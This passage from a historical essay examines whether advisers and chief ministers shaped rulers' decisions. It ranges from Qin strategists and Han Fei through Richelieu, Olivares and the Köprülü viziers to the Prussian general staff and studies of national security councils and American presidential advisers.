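Some of Qin's schemes seem to have had large effects. In 312 BCE, Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about 0.3 miles) if he would break his alliance with Qi. Sima Qian attributes the trick to Zhang Yi. The king broke the alliance, but Qin handed over only six *li*. The king attacked Qin in a fury and lost badly, and Qi did not help him. In about 260 BCE, after failing for two years to beat Zhao by force, Qin bribed officials in Zhao to have a capable commander dismissed. Zhao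 then suffered a crushing defeat. These were good schemes, but Qin also needed an army that could win the battles that followed.

The advice to form a "vertical" alliance of six states against Qin was sensible but mostly failed. Hui finds that Qin's 51 wars met only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the other three beat it without stopping its rise. The six states attacked one another in 27 of the period's 95 wars. Each would have gained if the others had fought Qin, and each preferred to take land from a neighbour. Advocates of the alliance had to change what six kings wanted, which Qin's strategists only had to encourage. Zhang Yi reportedly told his king that even brothers fight over money.

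Rulers were sometimes right to refuse a famous strategist's advice. In 316 BCE, according to Sima Qian, Zhang Yi wanted to attack Han, while the general Sima Cuo proposed conquering Shu, in modern Sichuan. Qin's king chose Shu, which became a rich source of grain and soldiers. By the 230s BCE, strategic advice could make less difference. Li Si then advised the future First Emperor to conquer the other states quickly, before they could form another alliance, and Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221. But Qin had held about half of the states' combined territory since 257, and Hui thinks unification was more or less inevitable after Qin broke up the last effective alliance in 247. Li Si's advice may have sped up the conquest, but it probably didn't decide who won.

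### Han Fei on persuading a ruler

Han Fei belonged to the ruling family of the state of Han, whose king ignored his advice. In an essay usually called "The Difficulties of Persuasion", he argues that the hard part of advising is knowing what the ruler privately wants, rather than knowing the right answer or expressing it well. A ruler who wants a noble reputation will think an adviser vulgar for talking about profit, while one who wants profit will think an adviser impractical for talking about reputation. The worst case is a ruler who secretly wants profit but pretends to care about reputation, because he will use the profitable advice and get rid of the man who gave it.

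Giving a ruler the right answer can be dangerous, as in Han Fei's story of a duke of Zheng who planned to attack a neighbour called Hu. The duke first married his daughter to Hu's ruler, then asked his ministers whom he should attack. When one of them said Hu, the duke had him executed for proposing to attack a relative. Hu relaxed its defences, and the duke conquered it. The minister had correctly worked out the duke's plan, and the duke used his execution to further it.

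Han Fei also thought that people hear the same advice differently depending on who gives it. In his example, rain damages a rich man's wall, and the man's son and a neighbour both warn him about thieves. When thieves come that night, the family admires the son's intelligence but suspects the neighbour. A foreign adviser is in the neighbour's position, so a correct prediction may count against him.

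Han Fei, writing for rulers, assumed that ministers were self-interested and dangerous. He recommended treating advice rather like a bid for a contract, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The minister makes a proposal, and the ruler assigns him the task and rewards him only if the result matches the proposal. This would discourage empty promises, but also bold plans with uncertain results. Han Fei also told rulers that they could take the credit for successes and let ministers take the blame for failures. Where rulers did this, later readers would struggle to tell who deserved the credit.

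### How the advisers died

Wu Qi, the reformer in Chu, ran to King Dao's body when the nobles attacked him in 381 BCE, and they shot him there with arrows. Some of the arrows hit the dead king, which was a capital crime. The next king executed the archers and their families, but Wu Qi's reforms did not survive.

Duke Xiao of Qin died in 338 BCE, and the crown prince whose tutors Shang Yang had punished came to the throne. Shang Yang's enemies accused him of plotting rebellion. He fled, failed to find safety abroad and tried to fight. After his death, the new king had his body torn apart by chariots.

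Han Fei went to Qin as an envoy in 233 BCE and died in custody there. In Sima Qian's version, the king of Qin admired Han Fei's writings, but Li Si, a former fellow student, warned the king that Han Fei would always favour his home state. Li Si then sent Han Fei poison in prison. By the time the king regretted the arrest, Han Fei was dead. The story is uncertain, and another early account blames the king.

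Li Si lasted longest and rose highest. When the First Emperor died in 210 BCE, Li Si joined a plot by the court official Zhao Gao to put a younger son on the throne. Zhao Gao then turned the new emperor against Li Si and, in 208, had him cut in two in the marketplace.

Wu Qi, Shang Yang and Li Si all died within about two years of losing the ruler who had protected them, and Han Fei never had such a protector in Qin. Foreigners and men of modest birth had few relatives, estates or soldiers of their own, so any power they gained from good advice depended on the ruler's support. That was probably part of their appeal, because a ruler could use them against the nobles without creating another powerful family.

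This list may exaggerate the danger, because violent deaths make memorable stories. Shen Buhai, who reformed the administration of Han, served as its chief minister for about fifteen years and died while his patron was still alive. Zhang Yi lost his position under a new king of Qin who disliked him, but he moved to Wei and died there of natural causes. Reformers who had taken privileges from the nobility were in more danger than diplomats, though their reforms could outlast them, as when the king who brought down Shang Yang kept his laws.

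## Chief ministers who governed for monarchs

Shang Yang and Nizam al-Mulk were chief ministers, so they gave orders as well as advice. So did three seventeenth-century chief ministers whose careers historians know in more detail: Cardinal Richelieu in France, the Count-Duke of Olivares in Spain and Köprülü Mehmed Pasha in the Ottoman Empire.

The eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi described two kinds of vizier. A vizier of execution carries out particular tasks the ruler gives him. A vizier of delegation can act in the ruler's place, for example by appointing judges, as long as he keeps the ruler informed. Al-Mawardi thought a ruler could have only one vizier of delegation, and he borrowed the Quranic argument that a second god would have ruined heaven and earth. *‘From Theory to Practice’ Origins of the Ottoman Grand Vizierate* (Yılmaz, 2024) argues that the Köprülü viziers fit al-Mawardi's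 account of delegation perfectly.

Other people had to obey a chief minister, so the best evidence about his advice comes from occasions when he had to persuade a monarch who could have refused. We can also compare ministers who held the same office under the same monarch, since the office can't explain why one did better than another.

### Richelieu and the king's confidence

Richelieu learned early how quickly a minister could fall. He lost his post as a secretary of state in 1617, when the young Louis XIII had his mother's favourite, Concino Concini, killed and forced her out of power. Richelieu returned to the royal council in 1624 with the queen mother's help and became chief minister that August.

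Richelieu's best-known early success was the siege of La Rochelle, a fortified Protestant port on the Atlantic coast, in 1627 and 1628. The royal army could surround the town by land, but English ships might still bring in food, so the besiegers built a barrier nearly a mile long across the harbour. England sent two fleets in 1628 and neither got through. The town surrendered in October, after hunger and disease had killed most of its inhabitants. Blocking the harbour was a good plan, but Richelieu needed engineers who could build the barrier and a king who would pay an army to wait for over a year. He was running the siege himself and had held the crown's chief naval office since 1626, so it is hard to credit the result to his advice.

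The crisis of November 1630, later called the Day of the Dupes, is better evidence. The queen mother had turned against Richelieu, and on about 10 November she told her son Louis to choose between them. Louis left for his hunting lodge at Versailles without speaking to Richelieu or looking at him. Richelieu thought his career was over, but friends persuaded him to make his case to Louis, who kept him. The queen mother eventually fled abroad. Her ally Michel de Marillac, who wanted peace with Spain and reform at home, died in captivity.

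Louis could have refused Richelieu that day but didn't, so persuasion probably mattered. It also decided policy, since Richelieu wanted to confront the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria. But Richelieu was mainly persuading the king to keep him as minister, which he had to do before he could do anything else in his remaining twelve years.

To avoid depending on argument alone, Richelieu filled the government with men who owed him their careers and placed people near the king who would report back to him. One of these informants was the Marquis of Cinq-Mars, a young man under his protection who became the king's favourite in 1639. Cinq-Mars turned on him and in 1642 plotted with the king's brother, seeking help from Spain. Richelieu's spies found out, and Cinq-Mars was beheaded that September, three months before Richelieu died in office. Richelieu could advise the king better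 than his rivals partly because he knew things they didn't.

Richelieu also made more use of an existing kind of official, the intendant, whom the crown sent to the provinces to supervise taxes, courts and soldiers. The king couldn't easily remove the many French officials who had bought their posts, but he could recall an intendant whenever he liked. According to *Masters or Servants* in the London Review of Books, war sometimes made administrative reforms such as this one easier to introduce, but more often made them harder. The crown had to withdraw most of the intendants during a revolt in 1648, but it later brought them back and kept them until the French Revolution.

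### Olivares and the same war

Olivares was Philip IV's mentor before Philip inherited the Spanish throne in 1621, and he dominated the government until 1643. He and Richelieu were born within two years of each other and spent much of their time in power fighting each other. Adams (1985), in *Richelieu and Olivares*, notes that Richelieu "died in triumph" and that Olivares "retired in defeat" about six weeks later.

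Olivares's main problem was that Castile paid for most of the wars of a monarchy that also included Catalonia, Portugal, Naples and the southern Netherlands. In the mid-1620s he proposed a "Union of Arms", a shared reserve of 140,000 men with a quota for each territory. Catalonia, whose quota was 16,000, had legal privileges that limited what the king could demand, and it refused.

After France entered the war against Spain in 1635, Olivares stationed troops in Catalonia, partly to make the province contribute. Catalan peasants rose against the soldiers in 1640, rebels killed the viceroy, and Catalonia's leaders put themselves under French protection. Portugal broke away that December, after Olivares had asked its nobles to help him fight the Catalans. The plan to share the burden of war was reasonable, but his attempt to enforce it led Spain to lose Portugal and, for more than a decade,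 much of Catalonia.

According to a review in the London Review of Books, the main argument of historian J. H. Elliott's short book comparing Richelieu and Olivares is that the two ministers were much more equally matched than people have often assumed. France had deep religious divisions and frequent rebellions, and Spain encouraged the Protestant revolt of 1625. France was also less unified than it looks in hindsight, because Béarn and Navarre had their own liberties. Richelieu's wartime taxes provoked more revolts, including a large one in 1636 and 1637 and another in Normandy in 1639. In 1636 a Spanish army took Corbie, about seventy miles from Paris, causing panic in the capital. If Richelieu had died that summer, historians might now be explaining why he failed.

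This looks like a case of offsetting advice. If both kings had able ministers, the difference in outcome would mostly reflect resources and luck. France had more than twice as many people as Spain and could move its armies within a fairly compact territory, while Olivares had to defend places as far apart as Flanders and Brazil. He was also unlucky that two revolts broke out in the same year. But the comparison can't show that the ministers were equally skilful. In 1628 Olivares intervened in a disputed succession in the Italian duchy of Mantua, which brought France into Italy against him. Many historians regard this as a serious mistake.

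Both ministers may have given their kings bad advice on the most important question. They foresaw the harm war would do and kept saying they wanted peace, but only on terms that would protect their kings' reputations. The London Review of Books finds it hard to see what either country had gained by 1640 that was worth the cost. If so, Richelieu was on the winning side of a war he might have done better to avoid, and his reputation for success is weak evidence of the quality of his counsel.

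The surviving record probably favours Richelieu as well. According to History Today's *Cardinal Richelieu*, he sponsored pamphlets in his favour, corrected the work of historians writing about current events and harshly repressed the press. Historians neglected Olivares because he failed and because most of his papers were lost, according to the London Review of Books' *The Count-Duke of Olivares*.

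### Köprülü Mehmed Pasha's five years

The Ottoman Empire comes closer to a controlled comparison because it replaced its grand viziers so quickly. Mehmed IV became sultan at seven, and from 1651 his mother, Hadice Turhan Sultan, ran the dynasty's affairs. Between September 1651 and September 1656 the court appointed ten grand viziers. One lasted five hours and another never took up the post. The eleventh, Köprülü Mehmed Pasha, stayed for five years and died of natural causes.

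Few people expected Köprülü Mehmed Pasha to become Ottoman grand vizier. *The rise of the Köprülü family* (Bekar, 2019) describes him as in his seventies or close to it, with money troubles and no memorable achievements. At the time, Venice was blockading the Dardanelles, the strait through which ships supplied Istanbul, and prices in the city had jumped.

In the traditional story, Köprülü set four conditions before accepting office:

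- the sultan would grant all his requests;
- nobody would put pressure on him over appointments;
- no other official would be allowed to rival him;
- the court would not listen to slander against him.

The story comes from the chronicler Naima, whose patron was Köprülü's nephew. The historian Metin Kunt doubts it because other chroniclers of the time leave it out, including two who served in the palace and should have known. But Bekar points out that such a bargain wouldn't have been unusual. An earlier grand vizier, Tarhuncu Ahmed Pasha, had asked for a free hand in 1652. Hadice Turhan agreed and dismissed the most powerful palace official at his request. Tarhuncu's strict financial measures made him many enemies, and after nine months the court dismissed and executed him.

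Tarhuncu and Köprülü therefore held the same office under the same regent, on similar terms. One difference was timing. In March 1656, soldiers angry at being paid in debased coins forced the palace to kill the leading eunuchs, who had been interfering with grand viziers for years. Köprülü took office six months later and faced much less organised opposition inside the palace. Luck also matters here, since a regent who keeps replacing her chief minister may eventually find one who lasts, even if he is no wiser than the others.

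Köprülü seems to have been unusually good at securing his position. Within two months he asked for the execution of a former finance minister whom Hadice Turhan was protecting. Naima thought he was testing how far the dynasty would support him, and the dynasty granted the request. When palace officials tried to save another of his enemies, he told the sultan that he would rather resign than share control and later be executed for the results. The sultan let him expel the officials. He used the Janissaries, the permanent infantry, to crush a mutiny by the palace cavalry, and then had cavalrymen execute Janissaries who had fought badly against Venice. After that, the two forces were unlikely to combine against him.

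In 1657 Köprülü broke the Venetian blockade and recovered the islands of Tenedos and Lemnos. That October the court moved to Edirne, about 150 miles from Istanbul, officially to prepare for a campaign. But repairs to the palace there had begun three months after Köprülü took office, and Bekar favours the explanation that he wanted to keep the sultan away from rival factions. Istanbul still had about 32,500 Janissaries, who were now too far away to march on the palace. The move also made it harder for anyone to offer the sultan different advice.

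The worst threat came in 1658, when about thirty provincial governors, led by Abaza Hasan Pasha of Aleppo, gathered with 30,000 men and demanded Köprülü's dismissal, and later his execution. A Dutch diplomat heard that the sultan had said he would rather lose his kingdom than his vizier. The chief mufti, the empire's highest religious authority, issued a ruling against the rebels, who began to run short of supplies and men. In early 1659 Abaza Hasan surrendered in return for a promise of mercy, but the government's commander had him and about thirty others killed.

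Court chroniclers presented this as the victory of a stern reformer over bandits, but Whitehead (2024), in *The Early Career of Köprülü Mehmed Pasha*, found evidence in the Ottoman archives of earlier ties between Köprülü and Abaza Hasan. They came from the same town and had belonged to the same rebel faction in the early 1650s, and one chronicler claimed that their wives were sisters. Köprülü himself had appointed Abaza Hasan to Aleppo, with control of much of its revenue. The surviving accounts agree that Abaza Hasan rebelled mainly because he feared Köprülü would execute him next. Köprülü deserves credit for surviving the crisis, but he had also helped to cause it.

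Bekar thinks royal support was the most important reason for Köprülü's success. This suggests that his skill made the sultan's authority more effective, and that he could have done little without that authority.

### What the sultan gained and risked

The young sultan Mehmed had good reasons to hand over power. Soldiers and officials had deposed and killed his father in 1648, and the mutineers of March 1656 had also asked for his mother's execution. A strong vizier could fight the dynasty's enemies and be hated for it in the sultan's place. The London Review of Books suggests that European kings may have used chief ministers in the same way, because a minister could be hated more safely than a king and disowned if necessary. Meanwhile, Hadice Turhan and Mehmed helped restore the dynasty's prestige by building a great mosque in Istanbul and touring the tombs of earlier sultans.

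Some historians attribute the Köprülüs' power to Mehmed's weakness and his passion for hunting. Bekar objects that a weak sultan also endangers his vizier, because the vizier's enemies can influence the sultan too. Mehmed's father had executed an able grand vizier in 1644 after favourites intrigued against him. On this view, Köprülü needed a sultan who would delegate but was firm enough to ignore everyone else.

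The main risk was that the vizier's household would replace the sultan's. Köprülü had several possible rivals killed, secured revenues for his son Fazıl Ahmed and got him a governorship. When Köprülü died in October 1661, the sultan immediately gave the seal of office to Fazıl Ahmed, who was twenty-six and had about two years of administrative experience. The English ambassador found it strange that a vizier had died peacefully after five years, and even stranger that his son had succeeded him. Fazıl Ahmed held office for fifteen years, the longest tenure of the century. His inexperience suggests that he relied heavily on the sultan's support and his father's network, at least at first.

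Mehmed installed his own man as chief eunuch and promoted a personal favourite to second vizier, but he didn't let either undermine the grand vizier, Fazıl Ahmed. While Fazıl Ahmed was away on campaign, a deputy protected his interests at court and worked closely with the sultan. Mehmed therefore had sources of information besides the grand vizier, without the factional fighting that had destroyed earlier viziers.

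That deputy was Kara Mustafa Pasha, Köprülü's son-in-law, who became grand vizier in 1676. In 1683 he led a huge army to Vienna, the Habsburg capital, and besieged it for two months. He left the hills outside the city poorly defended, and on 12 September a relief army of Poles and Germans attacked from there and routed his army. The sultan had him strangled in December.

Kara Mustafa had the same office, sultan and family network as Fazıl Ahmed, so his failure suggests that none of these was enough to ensure success. It also shows how delegation can expose a ruler to one man's gamble. Bekar argues that Mehmed reduced his own power by executing Kara Mustafa and dismissing the Köprülüs' clients. Mehmed lost the throne four years later, but further defeats in Hungary had also weakened him, so the purge was probably only part of the reason. The purge didn't free later sultans from the Köprülü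 household, which supplied seven of the fourteen grand viziers between 1683 and 1703. Only three came from the sultan's palace.

### Why able ministers are dangerous

A minister capable enough to save a throne may also be capable of helping someone take it. Egorov and Sonin formally modeled this risk in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011). They argue that a competent vizier is riskier because he can better tell which plotters are likely to succeed. Weak rulers therefore tend to choose mediocre but loyal viziers.

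To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all plots are strong and half are weak, and that if the vizier joins, strong plots succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 10%. He gains 100 if a plot he joins succeeds and loses 200 if it fails. If he can't tell strong plots from weak ones, joining one is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50 on average, so he stays loyal. If he can, joining a strong plot is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, so he betrays the ruler only when the plot is strong.

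Harsher punishment doesn't help much, because a ruler can only punish traitors if he survives. If the ruler raises the penalty to 800, joining a strong plot is still worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's co-authors, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is unsuited to precise forecasts. In newer work, Gehlbach and two colleagues are modelling a right-hand man who can try to take the ruler's place.

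Köprülü's appointment partly fits the original model. He was old, poor and obscure, so Hadice Turhan may have thought he would stay dependent on her. But she had rejected him in 1651 because he lacked the reputation to command respect, and she spent years looking for someone effective. Rulers in serious enough trouble may accept a minister who could threaten them because a weaker one couldn't help. Ottoman custom also limited the danger. A vizier might replace one sultan with another, but he couldn't take the throne himself because only members of the dynasty could become sultan.

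Execution was the most drastic way to control a minister. Caliph Harun al-Rashid destroyed the Barmakids, a family of viziers who had dominated his government for nearly sixteen years, and historians still aren't sure why. Executing a minister removes a threat, but the next minister learns to kill his rivals first. Six of the fifteen grand viziers who held office in the twelve years before Köprülü were executed, which may help explain why he was so ruthless.

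Dismissal was gentler. Philip IV let Olivares retire to his own estate near Madrid, then sent him further away to the town of Toro. Dismissal is safe only if the minister can't come back with an army. Olivares had no troops of his own, whereas an Ottoman governor with thousands of armed followers could refuse to go.

Rulers could also keep a minister's rivals within reach. Before she settled on Köprülü, Hadice Turhan recalled several exiled viziers to Istanbul so that she could replace the incumbent quickly, and she listened to council meetings from behind a screen. Once, when a judge she trusted contradicted the grand vizier, she interrupted and told the vizier to listen. These practices gave her better information and a credible threat of dismissal, but also made it harder for the vizier to govern. Köprülü's reported conditions would have deprived her of most of these tools.

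Many European writers thought it better to have no chief minister. Philip II of Spain told his son that it was unworthy of a king to let others rule for him, though Philip III handed much of the government to a favourite. Prince Gundaker von Liechtenstein, who had briefly held high office at the Austrian court, wanted to divide the work among several ministers. According to Yılmaz, he warned that a single minister could take on only so much work and might collapse under it, that decisions would stall whenever he was absent, and that his colleagues would make mistakes for lack of information. These problems would arise even if the minister were completely loyal.

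When Cardinal Mazarin, Richelieu's successor, died in March 1661, Louis XIV announced that he would be his own first minister. He divided the work among several capable men whom he supervised himself. Seven months later, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed IV gave his late vizier's office to the vizier's son. Louis's arrangement lasted the remaining fifty-four years of his reign, but it required an adult king willing to do the work, and Mehmed was only fourteen when the elder vizier took office in 1656.

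## General staffs and national security councils

A ruler who lost a minister like Richelieu or Köprülü had to hope he could find another as good. In the nineteenth century, Prussia tried to depend less on luck by training a body of officers, the general staff, to plan its wars. After the Second World War, many governments created similar bodies for foreign policy, called national security councils, in which diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officials advise the head of government together.

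### How Prussia trained its planners

Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who led the reforms that followed, couldn't stop the king from appointing princes and elderly nobles as commanders, but he could put a trained staff officer beside each of them to do much of the thinking.

Officers competed by examination for places at the war academy in Berlin, where they studied for three years. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857 to 1888, took only about a dozen of the best graduates each year and sent those who disappointed him back to their regiments. Even those he kept returned to command troops from time to time, so that they didn't forget what soldiers could do.

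Prussian staff officers also practised command, so they could make mistakes before they were responsible for real troops. From 1824 the army used a war game designed by a young officer called Reisswitz, in which two teams wrote orders and handed them to an umpire. The umpire moved the pieces on a map, rolled dice to determine losses, and told each team only what its own troops could have seen. Moltke also took his officers on staff rides through the countryside, where he described an imaginary enemy advance, had each of them write orders, and then criticised the results.

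Between wars, some staff officers wrote histories of past campaigns, others collected information on foreign armies, and a railway section worked out timetables for moving troops to the frontier. The staff revised the mobilisation plan regularly, so it stayed current.

Moltke thought no plan could reliably extend beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he told commanders what he wanted to achieve and left them to decide how. This is risky if commanders have different ideas of how to fight, but every Prussian army had a chief of staff from the same school, and two of these chiefs fifty miles apart would probably react to a surprise in similar ways.

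### The victories of 1866 and 1870

When Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866, Moltke used five railway lines to move about 200,000 men to the border in three weeks, while Austria had one line to the front. The Prussian armies started far apart and converged on the Austrians at Königgrätz on 3 July, where the last army to arrive struck the Austrian flank in the afternoon. Prussia won the war within seven weeks.

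Moltke was more than an adviser by then. The chief of staff had mostly made recommendations until that June, when the king allowed him to send orders directly to the armies. Prussia also benefited from a rifle that its soldiers could reload lying down and fire several times faster than the Austrian one, and from an alliance with Italy that forced Austria to keep a large army in the south.

The war with France in 1870 helps to separate these causes because this time France had the better rifle. The Germans had better artillery and more men, and the staff got more than 450,000 of them to the frontier in under three weeks, while French reservists were still crossing the country to find their regiments. By 2 September the Germans had captured Napoleon III and an entire army at Sedan. Since Prussia won with a better rifle and then with a worse one, it is more plausible that the staff made a real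 difference. But conscription also contributed to both victories, as did the diplomacy of Otto von Bismarck, the minister-president, which kept the other great powers out. Bismarck also had considerable influence over when Prussia fought, so these wars are not a fair sample of what its staff could do.

Much also went wrong. In 1866 supply trains jammed the lines behind the advancing armies, and in August 1870 a general attacked before Moltke wanted him to. The staff's advantage may have been that it made fewer mistakes than its opponents and recovered from them faster.

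That advantage didn't last, because the other powers copied it. By 1914 every major European army had a general staff with railway timetables, so each side's good planning largely offset the other's.

### Why good planning failed in 1914

France and Russia became allies in the 1890s, so Germany had to expect a war with both. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of staff from 1891 to 1906, wanted to send most of the army west, go through Belgium to get around the French defences, beat France in about six weeks, and then take the troops east by rail before Russia was ready. The historian Terence Zuber has argued that Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum was never a real war plan. Most specialists disagree, and in any case Schlieffen's successor, Moltke's nephew, did attack through Belgium in 1914.

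The railways handled the mobilisation superbly, carrying more than two million men on around 11,000 trains in about two weeks. But the right wing then had to advance on foot far beyond its railheads, and the French and British stopped the exhausted Germans at the Marne in September.

The plan was worse as grand strategy, which means matching military action to political aims. Invading Belgium brought Britain into the war, and Britain's navy could blockade Germany. The chancellor had known about the route for years, but nobody made the generals weigh its military advantage against the danger of another enemy. The chief of staff and the navy's leaders reported directly to the Kaiser, and the navy's leaders had spent over a decade building a fleet that alarmed Britain. Germany had no standing council where soldiers, sailors and diplomats had to compare their plans.

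On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he asked the younger Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that it was impossible. The year before, the staff had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern war. The Kaiser's hope rested on a misunderstanding, but he learned that his planners had left him with only one option.

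In *The Schlieffen Plan*, the historian Gerhard Ritter blamed the general staff for letting technical military reasoning crowd out politics. The staff's defenders can reply that choosing Germany's aims was the job of the Kaiser and his chancellor, which seems right. Planners can work out what a war would require, but somebody else has to decide whether it is worth fighting. Bismarck did this for Prussia in 1866, when he stopped the war before the army marched into Vienna, over the objections of the king and his generals. The defenders can also reply that a country facing two great powers had no good plan available. This is doubtful, because after 1871 the elder Moltke had planned to defend in the west, make only a limited attack in the east, and leave the diplomats to end the war.

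### Councils and miscalculation

A security council is supposed to provide what Germany lacked by making agencies argue with each other in front of the leader. Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) tests whether this improves decisions. It classifies governments by how information moved between the leader and the diplomatic, defence and intelligence agencies.

- In an integrated system, the agencies advise the leader together and can see and challenge each other's information.
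- In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader, but the agencies share little with one another.
- In a fragmented system, the leader largely keeps the agencies out of decisions, so they have little reason to collect useful information.

Germany in 1914 looks siloed by this definition. Jost's data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. For each international crisis that these countries started, he compared the leader's goals with what the country had achieved by the end. Countries fell short of those goals in over half of the crises. Leaders with integrated systems were significantly less likely to start a crisis that failed. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, considers the most important result to be that the design of these institutions was a better predictor of performance than whether the country was a democracy.

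Jost's case studies include two crises under Mao Zedong. In 1962, when Mao still consulted his agencies, China handled a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan without serious misjudgement. By 1969 Mao distrusted the party's officials and had cut himself off from them. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting Moscow to ease its pressure on China, but Moscow increased it. Some Chinese diplomats had privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe. Because Mao was in charge both times, his personality alone can't explain the different outcomes. But the opponents also differed, and in 1969 China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution.

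The American escalation in Vietnam in 1965 shows that an organisation's accurate warning can have no effect if the leader doesn't want to hear it. Several rounds of war games had forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. President Lyndon Johnson made many of his decisions at Tuesday lunches with a few advisers and often bypassed the National Security Council.

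The main weakness of this research is that leaders choose their own institutions. According to Jost, they tend to choose integrated ones when they don't feel threatened by their officials, and leaders who feel secure may do better in crises for other reasons. Allies of the United States are also more likely to have integrated systems, as Mastro notes, and American support could help them get what they want whatever their councils are like.

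Mastro also objects that the case studies treat the agencies' information as clearer than it was. Officials are often as uncertain as the leader, and agencies interpret the same evidence differently. In a large government, somebody has usually predicted any given disaster, so finding the correct warning in an archive afterwards doesn't show a better system would have picked it out from the incorrect ones. A leader who receives good information may still fit it to what he already believes.

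### What advisers told eight American presidents

Advisers might push a leader towards their own preferences as well as provide better information. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) studied this using the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. About 29% were formal meetings of the National Security Council and the rest were informal. The paper split the records into 104,504 separate contributions by 1,134 people.

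The researchers needed to measure how hawkish each person was, or how inclined to favour force, without inferring it from what the person recommended. Cold War surveys had asked other members of the American foreign policy elite fifteen questions on matters such as containing communism by force. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict those answers from biographical facts, including party, education, decade of birth and military service, and then applied it to the people in the meetings.

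In a sample of 258 meetings, about one in three of the presidents' contributions asked for information or opinions, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. Advisers' backgrounds also predicted their advice. Someone more hawkish than 80% of participants was 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than someone more hawkish than only 20%.

The researchers identified 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, a category that runs from verbal threats to the use of force. They averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more often. With other factors held constant, the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting was 0.14 for the most dovish group in the data, or one every seven meetings, and 0.42 for the most hawkish, or one every two or three. The same comparison for the president's own hawkishness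 gave nearly equal figures, 0.26 and 0.28.

Presidents may matter more than these results suggest. The data include only eight of them, so one unusual president could hide a real effect, and all of them could have overruled their advisers. The result for advisers is more solid because they varied so much within each administration. It held when the researchers compared meetings under the same president, and when they looked only at crises. In a separate test that didn't use the meetings, they found that the United States entered more military disputes in months when its senior officials were more hawkish.

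This evidence still calls for caution because nobody assigned advisers to meetings at random, and a president who already wanted to act could have invited the hawks. Jost and colleagues controlled for the topics on the agenda, which only partly solves this problem. Their scores for advisers are guesses based on biographies, so two people with the same background get the same score whatever they believed. The Eisenhower administration accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions. Advisers can also leak information or criticise the president in public, so some of their influence may come from this pressure rather than their advice.

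This is probably the best statistical evidence that advisers change what a powerful leader does. But the researchers measured whether decisions were more conflictual, not whether they were wise, and advisers can presumably move a president towards bad policies as well as good ones. In a talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Schub, one of the four researchers, attributes the hawks' success to deference from others, especially conservative leaders who admire the traits that go with hawkishness. Discussion doesn't reliably correct for biases that favour conflict, either. The experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* found that groups were about as prone to several of them as individuals were.

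### Does an experienced leader get more from advisers?

Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that experienced advisers don't make up for a president's inexperience, although many inexperienced presidents have promised voters that they would surround themselves with such people. She treats the leader as an employer who has to supervise experts. An experienced leader knows which questions to ask and can tell when an adviser is glossing over a difficulty, so advisers prepare more carefully. Under an inexperienced leader, confident advisers with strong views face less scrutiny, and their experience can make matters worse by making them harder to challenge.

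Saunders compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, which several of the same advisers helped to plan. Dick Cheney was defence secretary for the first and vice president for the second, and Colin Powell went from chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to secretary of state. The first President Bush had run the CIA and served as a diplomat in China. His son came to office with almost no foreign policy experience, and his administration planned very poorly for the occupation of Iraq. The comparison is unusually close but far from perfect, because expelling an army from Kuwait is easier than governing Iraq, and the attacks of September 2001 had changed what officials and voters were willing to risk.

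In their American records, Jost and colleagues found that hawkish advisers pushed decisions towards conflict about as much under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. This counts against the view that experienced leaders are harder to sway, but the records cover only eight presidents, too few to settle the matter. Saunders's claim about scrutiny could also still be right, since an experienced president might follow hawkish advisers just as often but make them produce a better plan.

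### Why autocrats keep their agencies apart

Jost thinks many rulers do without integrated councils, even if these give better advice, because a well-informed bureaucracy is also dangerous to its leader. Officials who meet every week learn what their colleagues think of the ruler, and generals and intelligence chiefs who can pool information about a foreign enemy can also pool information about the palace guard.

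We can illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose a ruler who fails in a crisis has a one-in-five chance of losing power, and that letting his agencies share information would cut the chance of failure from 60% to 40%. Sharing would then reduce his risk of losing power by 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04, or four percentage points. If he believes it would also raise the risk of a coup by five points, he will keep the agencies apart, even though every extra failure harms the country, because he would lose power after only a fifth of them.

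Jost argues that a ruler with serious foreign enemies will tend to keep his agencies in separate silos, because he still needs reports from each, while one whose survival depends on domestic politics can risk shutting them out. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 switched from one type of arrangement to another, most of them years after taking office.

Elected leaders face a milder version of the problem. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, weakened the security institutions he had inherited from Britain, partly to protect his domestic programme. In 1961 he set up outposts on land that China also claimed, expecting China not to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that India couldn't hold the outposts. China defeated India the following year.

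Pakistan kept its agencies siloed because its civilian leaders feared military coups. In the 1990s the prime minister could hear from diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officials in a cabinet committee, but the agencies had few ways to check each other's claims. When Nawaz Sharif approved an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, he had no good way to test what the army told him, although Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate the incursion. Pakistan had to withdraw that July, and in October the army overthrew Sharif despite the siloing.

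## Defence intellectuals in the Cold War

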